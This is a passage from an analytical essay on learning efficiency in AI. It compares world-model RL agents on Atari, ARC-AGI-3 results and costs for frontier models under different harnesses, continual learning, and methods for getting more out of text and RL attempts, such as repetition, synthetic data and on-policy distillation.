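| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |

In the frozen models, balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced off paddles incorrectly. The researchers repeated the test on all 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. The new policies did worse than the originals on 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent. Each agent was trained only once, so individual scores are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent across agents.

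A likely explanation is that an agent normally keeps returning to the real game. If it learns a trick that works only because of a flaw in the model, the trick fails in real play, and the failure becomes new training data. A policy trained in a frozen model never gets that correction. The evidence for this is mixed, because when the researchers froze the models partway through training, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not.

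Better models should reduce the problem. In a related test, training the models to draw the ball more accurately raised DIAMOND's result from −9.6 to −1.0, though someone had to specify that the ball mattered. Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can learn something useful in a fixed model if the model is large and the recordings it was trained on cover what the policy needs. For the smaller Atari models, imagined practice extends real experience but doesn't replace it.

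### Counting the imagined games

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against calling these agents fast learners in the human sense. He imagines someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes to learn the rules, then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing chess in their head. It would be odd to say that this person mastered chess in 15 minutes. On this view, imagined games still count as experience when comparing an algorithm with a brain, even if avoiding real games is useful in practice.

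With its published settings, EfficientZero V2 makes one update per real step, and each update draws on 256 stored moments. It searches each moment again using 16 imagined moves, which makes 4,096 imagined moves for every real one. With its published settings, DreamerV3 also trains on each stored step about 256 times on average, and imagines 15 steps from each.

| Agent | Real steps per game | Average uses of each step | Imagined moves per game |
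|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 8 | none |
| BBF | 100,000 | 256 | none |
| DreamerV3 | 100,000 | 256 | 384 million |
| EfficientZero V2 | 100,000 | 256 | 410 million |

Both planning agents imagine around 400 million moves, about eight times as many as DQN actually makes. At Atari's 15 decisions a second, that many moves would take about ten months of continuous play. Many of the imagined moves are slight variations on the same few situations, so the agents learn less from them than they would from ten months of fresh play. People also rehearse in their heads, and their brains replay memories during rest and sleep, but they don't get through ten months' worth of Atari play in two hours.

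I think Byrnes is right about the comparison with brains, but the objection matters less for cost, because an imagined move uses only computing.

The objection is harder to apply to BBF, which doesn't train on imagined games. BBF also does less training than its replay ratio suggests. It makes 800,000 updates per game, compared with 12.5 million for DQN, because it has much less experience to train on.

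### What the saved experience costs

Training times vary widely among agents that play for the same two hours.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Chip time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 4 to 4.5 hours (RTX 3090) |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 | 5 hours (A100) |
| Simulus | 1.64 | 0.98 | about 24 hours (RTX 3090) |
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 | 34 hours, plus 512 processor cores |

The A100, a data-centre chip, is roughly twice as fast as the RTX 3090, a gaming chip. At $2 an hour, training BBF costs about $10 per game. IRIS, another world-model agent, took 84 A100-hours and scored lower than BBF, so a world model doesn't guarantee good value.

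Planning itself can take little computing. On 20 simulated control tasks, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 points, close to the 741 averaged by TD-MPC2, another planning agent. On the one task where Wang and colleagues measured computing, EfficientZero V2 used nearly 800 times fewer FLOP per decision than TD-MPC2. Training times differed much less, at 2.7 hours for EfficientZero V2 and 3.3 for TD-MPC2, because the two agents train their networks in similar ways. Reducing the computing needed for planning would matter more on a working robot, which has to choose its moves with a small onboard computer.

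To find out whether learning from less experience takes more compute, we need to compare agents that perform equally well. DQN is the obvious comparison for BBF, but Schwarzer and colleagues don't give DQN's training time on the same chips. BBF makes one-sixteenth as many updates as DQN, so it uses more compute only if each update takes more than 16 times as much. Each update probably does, since BBF has a much wider and deeper network and also learns to predict future states.

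A cleaner comparison uses BBF at two settings. With eight updates per step, it roughly matches DQN's final performance after 100,000 steps, which take 5 A100-hours. With two updates per step, it reaches that level before 200,000 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues report that 40,000 steps at this setting take 0.5 A100-hours, so 200,000 would take 2.5. Using about half the experience therefore takes about twice the compute.

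The extra 2.5 hours cost $5 and save at most 100,000 steps, or 1.85 hours of play, so more updates are worthwhile only if an hour of real experience costs more than about $2.70. They are not worthwhile for a game simulator, since AlphaStar's practice cost less than a cent an hour by the earlier estimate. They could be worthwhile for a robot that needs a person to watch it, because an hour of its experience costs far more than $2.70.

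Beyond a certain point, extra compute helps very little. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF, each learning from the average of all five copies' estimates. At two updates per step, this raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 but took 8.11 times as much chip time. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes only about four times as much and, in Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, brings the IQM above 1. Making a single BBF network about five times larger took 14.03 times as much chip time and lowered the IQM to 0.72, probably because the network overfitted its two hours of data.

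A better algorithm can learn more from the same experience with little extra computing. BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR, the agent it was based on, with the same experience and nearly the same computing. It also performed about as well as EfficientZero in less than a quarter of the running time.

On games that suit it, BBF learns to play at human level from a random start with about as much experience as the tester had, and possibly with no more computation. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so BBF's five hours use at most 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP. On the earlier central estimate, which is very uncertain, a person's brain does about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP in 111 minutes.

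### Why language models rarely practise in imagination

RL on language models rarely uses a separate world model, because most of this training uses problems that a program can check. Running a set of software tests usually takes a few seconds and gives the true result. A neural network that predicted the result would often take more compute and sometimes be wrong.

Practicing in an imagined environment also wouldn't remove the main expense in Erdil and colleagues' estimate, which is the computing used to write each attempt. Even if another network predicted the computer's replies, the model would still have to write every command.

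Imagined practice becomes more useful when the real response is slow or involves people. A language model that learns to run scientific experiments may wait hours for one result, and a medical assistant can't practise on thousands of real patients. Developers already use language models to simulate patients and customers in training. Similarly, engineers commonly teach chatbots what people prefer by training a "reward model" on human ratings and using it to score new answers, because asking a person every time would be too expensive. However, a reward model predicts only how people would rate an answer, not what would happen next. Pretrained models also contain a lot of knowledge about how the world works, and some can write their own world model as a computer program.

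Imagined practice would save the most time and money in settings where real experience is slow and expensive to collect, such as a hospital or a company, but it is also hardest to use there. A model of Pong needs to predict the movement of only one ball and two paddles, and the Atari models often failed at that. A model of a hospital or a company would have to predict far more, and correcting its errors would still require real experience.

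## Does broad earlier training make new tasks quick to learn?

World models help a learner get more from its experience of the current task. A learner can also use experience from other tasks, as a cyclist does when first riding a moped. Researchers call this transfer. In the cost formula, it means spending more on F, the one-time earlier training, to lower n, the number of interactions each new task takes.

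### Fine-tuning, meta-learning and in-context learning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on examples of a new task. Because the network already detects useful patterns, it needs fewer examples than one that starts from random parameters. A handful of examples was enough to help on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. Each of its puzzles gives a few paired grids of coloured squares, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In 2020 the best program, a brute-force search over hand-written operations, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2024 fine-tuning on each puzzle's own examples raised the top score to 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the newer test.

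Meta-learning makes adaptation itself the thing to be learned. The training program gives an agent a huge variety of tasks, with several tries at each, and lets it remember its earlier tries. It then adjusts the agent's weights to increase

**average over tasks of (reward on try 1 + reward on try 2 + … + reward on try k)**

An agent that uses its first try to find out how a task works may earn less reward on that try but more on every later one, so this training favours useful exploration. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task only through its memory.

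DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), applied this to RL on a large scale. Its tasks take place in simulated 3D rooms where hidden rules determine what objects turn into when they touch. The simulator can combine rooms, goals and rules into more than 10^40 tasks, and the training program kept choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. On tasks it had never seen, AdA usually improved within a few tries, about as quickly as people. It had practised for billions of steps to become that quick, and it was only that quick within this family of worlds.

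In-context learning in language models works in a similar way, except that nobody designs the tasks. To predict the next word of a document, a network often has to learn something from earlier in the text, such as an invented name or an unfamiliar notation. Pretraining therefore favours networks that can learn from their input. This ability could be much broader than AdA's, because text covers far more than one family of games.

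### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests that possibility with 135 small games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to discover the controls and the goal without instructions.

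The designers also removed many of the visual clues that helped people so much in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The games do rely on some basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far.

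To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Those results add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

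The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

**level score = min(1.15, h/a)²**

Here a is the number of actions the AI system used and h is the median number used by people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%, where ARC Prize ends the run. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

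### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games that ARC Prize uses for such tests. That is very low even for this strict formula, which would give 4.8% to a system that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

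OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

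The harness had already proved important for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes. With them, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the standard harness. An in-context learner's knowledge of a game exists only in its input, so deleting its reasoning erases part of what it has learned. The people in the test kept their memories between moves, so the adapter allows a closer comparison with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because that harness treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation believes a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

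The newest models also score high, but still depend on memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

Astra also did well on the test's main measure, the number of actions used. At its maximum reasoning setting, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, which is still true of brute-force methods.

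ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player, then switched to the median, which is easier to match, so that one lucky run would count for less. The median is still demanding in one respect, because it covers only people who completed the level and excludes many who got stuck. But people had little reason to save actions. The foundation paid them $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. A person told to use as few moves as possible might do considerably better.

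### Writing down the rules

Astra's saved notes show how it used so few actions. It described each game in a compact notation that it made up during play. In one game it planned its next moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colour numbers it used to identify two mechanisms. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record where the player stood, that it carried nothing, and which way it faced. Other notes listed what each control did and which plans were unfinished.

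These notes serve much the same purpose as EMPA's explicit rules, but Astra produced a suitable notation for each new game without a hand-written rule language. Broad training can therefore replace at least some of that hand-built knowledge.

Astra went further when it could run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. It checked the predictions against what happened on screen. The people in the test had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results separately.

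Older models can do something similar if engineers build a harness that makes them do it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness that makes the model predict the result of each batch of actions. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, though they reran games that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result.

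Scores on public games are less reliable because engineers can adapt a harness to games they have seen. In one early test, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's result is stronger evidence of transfer because it came from private games and a general-purpose interface.

It is harder to know how much the test games differed from what Astra had trained on. A company can generate millions of puzzles in the style of a test and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, but outsiders cannot tell how many games like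 the private ones Astra trained on. If it trained on many, its fast learning would be more like AdA's, which came from long practice in one family of worlds.

Networks can do well on puzzles of a fixed kind without broad pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes competitive results on the earlier tests from networks with 7 million parameters and no pretraining. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winning score in the contest a year earlier was 24%, on private puzzles. Small networks have done less well on ARC-AGI-3. The winner of a preview contest in 2025 used RL to train a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

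### The price of a game

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 private games. Dividing the cost of each run by 55 gives these figures:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness: score | Cost per game | Provider adapter: score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
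| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

With the adapter, more reasoning made the whole run cheaper, probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves, and each move requires processing the record of the game again. In the cost formula, a higher c reduced n enough to lower the total.

Astra's best-scoring run cost about 27 times as much per game as paying people to try one. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. But Astra finished nearly every game, while people finished 42% of the public ones. At that rate, each game a person completes costs about $35 in fees and bonuses, and Astra costs about ten times as much. People probably finish fewer of the private games, which are harder, and that would narrow the difference further.

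Astra's bill leaves out the training that made it able to play, an expense shared with many other users, and the participants' fee leaves out their upbringing and schooling. The fee mostly pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the brain's energy, priced as electricity, costs 0.067 cents per game. Comparing that with $342 would be misleading, because the price of running a model also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

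Specialised systems can be far cheaper than Astra. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard after running on a single workstation chip for nine hours. At $2 an hour, that is $18, or about 33 cents a game if the run covered 55 games. The agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, without training on the test games. Frieder had to shrink the model to fit the chip and tune much of the surrounding software. A general-purpose model avoids this one-time engineering, but the result suggests that the minimum price for this kind of learning is far below Astra's.

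### Do models learn these games as people do?

A model that needs few actions may not learn the way people do. Botos and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4-Pro took close to the same number of steps as people before a first win. They also looked at which games each learner could solve and at activity in people's brains. They tested eight reasoning models on 12 games with nine levels each.

The best model solved fewer levels than people did, but about as many as EMPA (64%) and far more than double DQN (28%). The weakest model solved 11%. Zelda was easy for both models and people, but the models did far worse than people on Lemmings, where the player has to guide other characters. In one run the researchers examined closely, a model wrote the most reasoning at the start of an attempt and when something new happened, and much less during routine play. One would expect this pattern from a learner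 that was revising its idea of the rules.

To compare the models with the brain, the researchers showed the models the game states that the players had seen and recorded the activity inside each network. They then tested how well this activity predicted each player's brain-scan signal on held-out data. In visual areas, the correlation between prediction and signal reached 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, compared with less than 0.015 for the RL agents. A network of the same design with random weights did about as badly as the RL agents, so the advantage came from training.

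Even a correlation of 0.10 explains only about 1% of the variation in the signal, though scanner data are noisy and similar studies of people listening to stories find values in the same range. More importantly, the match between the model and the brain data has little to do with learning. Cutting the model's record of the game to a tenth of its length hardly changed the result, and neither did leaving out the general hints about how such games work. The brain data support the idea that pretraining gives models a somewhat human-like way of representing a scene. The evidence that models learn from the scene as people do comes from their behaviour. They closely match people in discovery speed but have lower success rates.

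The games in both studies are also unusually well suited to quick learning. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one observation can be enough to learn a rule. Real tasks are often less predictable. To be fairly sure that a sales pitch works 60% of the time and not 50%, any learner needs more than a hundred attempts, however well it reasons. The games also have fixed goals and end within minutes, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

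### Learning that lasts

A more serious objection is that Astra's skill at a game lasts only as long as the session. Its weights don't change while it plays, so unless someone supplies its old notes, it has to discover the rules again the next time. A person who solves a game on Monday will be faster on Tuesday and may be better at similar games too. For a job that takes months to learn, keeping what was learned matters more than speed in the first ten minutes. Without lasting memory, the n(e + c) part of the cost formula recurs in every session.

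Researchers in continual learning try to make such gains last, either by storing notes or by changing the weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two approaches on a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appeared eight times, each time with a new grid and often after a long gap. On each puzzle, the system received one penalty point for every wrong answer and every demonstration it requested, up to eight of each. If it failed the puzzle, it received the full 16 points.

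After the stream, the researchers froze the system and gave it 100 new puzzles based on the familiar rules and 100 based on rules it had never met. They compared its costs with those of the same system without any memory of the stream:

**share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory**

| What the system kept | Model | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
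| Its own notes | Qwen3.5-9B | −1% | −1% |
| Its own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | 0% |
| Past demonstrations | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| A tested program for each rule | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| Changes to its weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

Only the weight changes improved results on new rules by clearly more than chance. Notes and programs helped a system repeat what it had done but didn't make it better at solving unfamiliar puzzles, even though all the rules are built from the same 160 basic operations.

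Some of the failures with notes were simple engineering problems. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the software displayed only six notes at a time and selected them before receiving the next task, so the right rule appeared on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the researchers instructed GLM to write, test and reuse a program for each task, its saving on familiar rules rose to 74%. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones may be better at selecting what to keep.

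The weight training used a method called DAgger, in which Qwen played and the larger GLM model supplied the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen reached. Between rounds, the training program adjusted a small set of extra weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. After training, Qwen solved about 50 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, up from 18. Part of that gain came from learning to use the software, since the untrained model had solved 31 without it. Training on two users' tasks at once raised the saving on new rules to 40%, but adding two more users didn't raise it further.

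Changing a model's weights to learn new tasks can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Lenton and colleagues cite evidence that RL on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples, but that forgetting can still be severe over a long series of tasks. Notes can also fail. In another study they cite, a memory that the model kept rewriting improved its performance at first and then made it worse.

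The scores also measure only feedback, not the computing used for training, so they don't show which approach is cheaper. DAgger needs a teacher that can already do the work. The researchers also tried training Qwen by RL on its own results and having it teach itself, but their first attempts failed. A company that wants a model to learn a job no other model can do would need one of those two methods to work.

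## Can language models get more out of each text and each attempt?

GPT-6 Astra can learn a game in minutes because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text and practice. That earlier training would need less data if models learned more from each page in pretraining, or from each attempt in RL. Text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% each year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold.

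### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it several times. Each passage changes the model's weights only slightly, so one pass leaves a lot unlearned. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that after about 40 passes further repetition adds very little, according to the summary in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues also found that training on 200 billion tokens twice gave nearly the same results as training on 400 billion tokens once.

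The benefit fades because the model learns the generally useful patterns first. Later passes increasingly teach it incidental details, such as the exact wording of one web page. Memorising these doesn't help it predict new text and eventually makes its predictions worse, which is called overfitting.

Training on the same text several times reduces the need for new text but doesn't save compute, because four passes over one trillion tokens take as much arithmetic as one pass over four trillion. A developer therefore gains little from repetition as long as new text costs almost nothing to download.

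### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is within the range a person might hear by adulthood. Repeating the text and enlarging the network soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling every weight towards zero, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did better again, and their loss followed

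**L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43**

where N is the number of parameters in billions. However large the network, the predicted loss never falls below 3.43. The best model without the stronger weight decay reached 3.75.

Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model tends to learn somewhat different patterns, so the average is more accurate than any single model. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size.

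The paper's headline result, a 5.17-fold saving in data, is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the researchers trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

Training the ensemble took a lot of compute, about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule for ensembles suggests. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a one-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of fresh text, about a hundred times as much as the ensemble had. Ensembles therefore make sense only when more text is unavailable or very expensive.

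Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", can replace an ensemble with a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage. Distillation helped even when the teacher was no larger than the student.

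The researchers also tried their methods on an existing three-billion-parameter model that was learning mathematics. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. Part of that difference comes from better tuning, because smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

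These savings are small compared with the 50,000-fold difference in data between people and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Byrnes, who objected to leaving imagined games out of an agent's experience, takes a similar view of repeated text. He thinks repetition is useful to an engineer who is short of data but doesn't make the algorithm more like a brain.

### Having a model rewrite its own library

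A model can also turn old text into new text. Yang and colleagues' method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, starts from the fact that documents are related. A research paper and the program that implements it share an idea, but ordinary pretraining treats them as separate. The method works in three steps:

1. A search program finds pairs of similar documents in the training text.
2. A model that has already trained on the text learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
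3. This "synthesizer" writes a new document for each of many real ones, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

For instance, the synthesizer wrote an essay on espresso machines when given a forum post about San Diego coffee houses. The synthesizer adds no outside facts, but its texts let the final model train on the same ideas in other settings.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, each model trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The first trained on the same 10 billion real tokens 20 times, the second on a mix of those tokens and 75 billion synthetic ones, and the third on 200 billion different real tokens. Adding the synthetic text improved scores on question-answering tests 42% as much as adding the extra real text did. In a run five times as long, it improved them just under half as much. An essay on the forum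 LessWrong puts the best result, from tests that include a 6-billion-parameter model, at roughly 60%.

The longer run is less impressive than its average suggests. The comparison model had only 482 billion different tokens, about ten times the 50 billion available to the others, because the researchers had no more. On two tests of predicting text, the synthetic documents provided only about a sixth of the gain from real ones. Automated checks also found factual errors in 8.7% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

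The experiments compare final training runs of the same length but don't count the compute used to make the synthetic text. Writing 75 billion tokens would add about an eighth to the final run's compute, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on it. The model that writes this text also has to be pretrained. If that takes a run as long as the final one, the whole procedure uses more than twice the compute of the final run alone.

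### Warming up on patterns without meaning

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model on sequences of 12 by 12 grids before training it on language. In each sequence, a different small random network determines how each cell changes according to its neighbours. To predict the next grid, the model must work out the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers hoped this would teach it to find patterns in its input, which is also useful for reading.

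Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of grids before training on ordinary text. Even counting this warm-up, they reached the final performance of models trained without it 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A 1.6-fold speedup means 38% fewer tokens and about 38% less compute. A warm-up on ordinary web text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens.

Two later studies from autumn 2026 disagree about whether this works. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 2026) mostly used sequences of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. A 3-billion-parameter model with this warm-up averaged 62.3 on a set of tests after 63 billion tokens of text, compared with 62.0 after 84 billion tokens without it. The warm-up used about 1% of the compute and saved at least 21 billion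 tokens, though this figure comes from one pair of runs. The average gain was 1.3 points at this size and 0.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that training models on brackets didn't reliably improve their grammar but did help them retrieve information from much earlier in a text. Training on cellular automata helped about as much. Training them to delete duplicates, which doesn't require finding any particular earlier position, lowered scores by 7.2 points.

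In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a similar benefit, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. But starting the network's word representations from smaller random numbers improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the benefit of the warm-up disappeared. In this experiment, the grids seem to have made up for a poor starting point.

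When Stern and colleagues held total compute fixed, synthetic warm-ups never beat using all the compute on real text, even with only 100 million tokens of real text. But that test made only about three passes over the text, by the usual formula, and repetition still works almost as well as fresh data in that range. The test therefore doesn't show which is better after 20 passes. When they added the warm-up to the normal training, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not those with a billion.

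The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models with fewer than a billion parameters predict text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured larger models' test scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary how the network starts. Until someone tests that at 3 or 7 billion parameters, the 21-billion-token result is weak evidence of a general shortcut.

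### What works with a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge limits models to 100 million words of text, so entrants can't make up for a poor method with more text, but they used to make up for it by training on the same text more times. In 2024, models that made more passes over the text did better, so in 2025 the organisers capped training at a billion words in total, or ten passes over the full 100 million.

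Charpentier and colleagues report that the most popular idea under that cap was curriculum learning, which presents text in a planned order, such as easy to hard. The most effective entries instead changed the network's design or the training exercise. One winner was a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in words hidden at random. Each pass hides different words, so the same sentence becomes a new exercise, which may be why such models get more out of repeated text. More computation did not reliably raise scores.

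Neither pictures nor feedback from a teacher model had helped much. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the next contest, merges the tracks for both into the main tracks and adds a new one for English, Dutch and Chinese.

| Method | Text saved | Compute | Largest test | Stronger teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes | up to about 4-fold | unchanged | 8.7 billion parameters, 178 billion tokens | no |
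| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75-fold (5.17-fold predicted) | many times more | five models of 1.4 billion parameters | no |
| Synthetic documents | about half the benefit of 10 to 20 times more text | up to double or more | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | no |
| Synthetic warm-up | none to 38% | none to 38% saved | 7 billion parameters, 75.5 billion tokens | no |

### Grading every token

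RL learns inefficiently from each attempt because its feedback is coarse. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same grade. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way of using compute to find good examples to imitate. A stronger model can provide far more detailed feedback.

On-policy distillation lets the student write its own attempt, then has a teacher model read it. For each token, the grade is

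**grade = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability)**

Suppose the student gave a 50% probability to the step it took and the teacher gives it 2%. The grade is −3.2, and training makes that step less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the grade is zero. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 grades, so the student can learn from a failed attempt where it went wrong.

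Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote. A good teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so the student never practises recovering from them. Lenton and colleagues addressed this problem with DAgger training, in which the larger GLM model supplied better replies for situations that Qwen had reached.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL in 2025. Both runs began with the same 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 55.0% of the problems in a mathematics competition. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation would cost $3,600 and RL about $36,000.

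Having a teacher four times the student's size read each attempt roughly doubles the arithmetic per attempt. The method still saves computation overall because it needs far fewer attempts.

The BabyLM contest's rules forbade showing the student the teacher's probabilities, which on-policy distillation uses. The weak results of BabyLM entries that learned from a teacher therefore don't count against on-policy distillation.

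### Learning from an error message

Many tasks already produce useful feedback that GRPO ignores. A failed program, for example, often comes with a message giving the line where it crashed. Self-distillation uses such messages without a stronger model:

1. The model attempts the task and receives the written feedback.
2. The same model reads its attempt again, this time with the feedback in its input.
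3. With that hindsight, it assigns different probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Training moves the original model, which hasn't seen the feedback, towards those probabilities.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere introduced a version called SDPO in January 2026. On competitive programming, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with about a quarter as many attempts. SDPO requires one extra pass over each attempt, which takes little compute compared with generating it. But the method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback, so a weak model may gain little.

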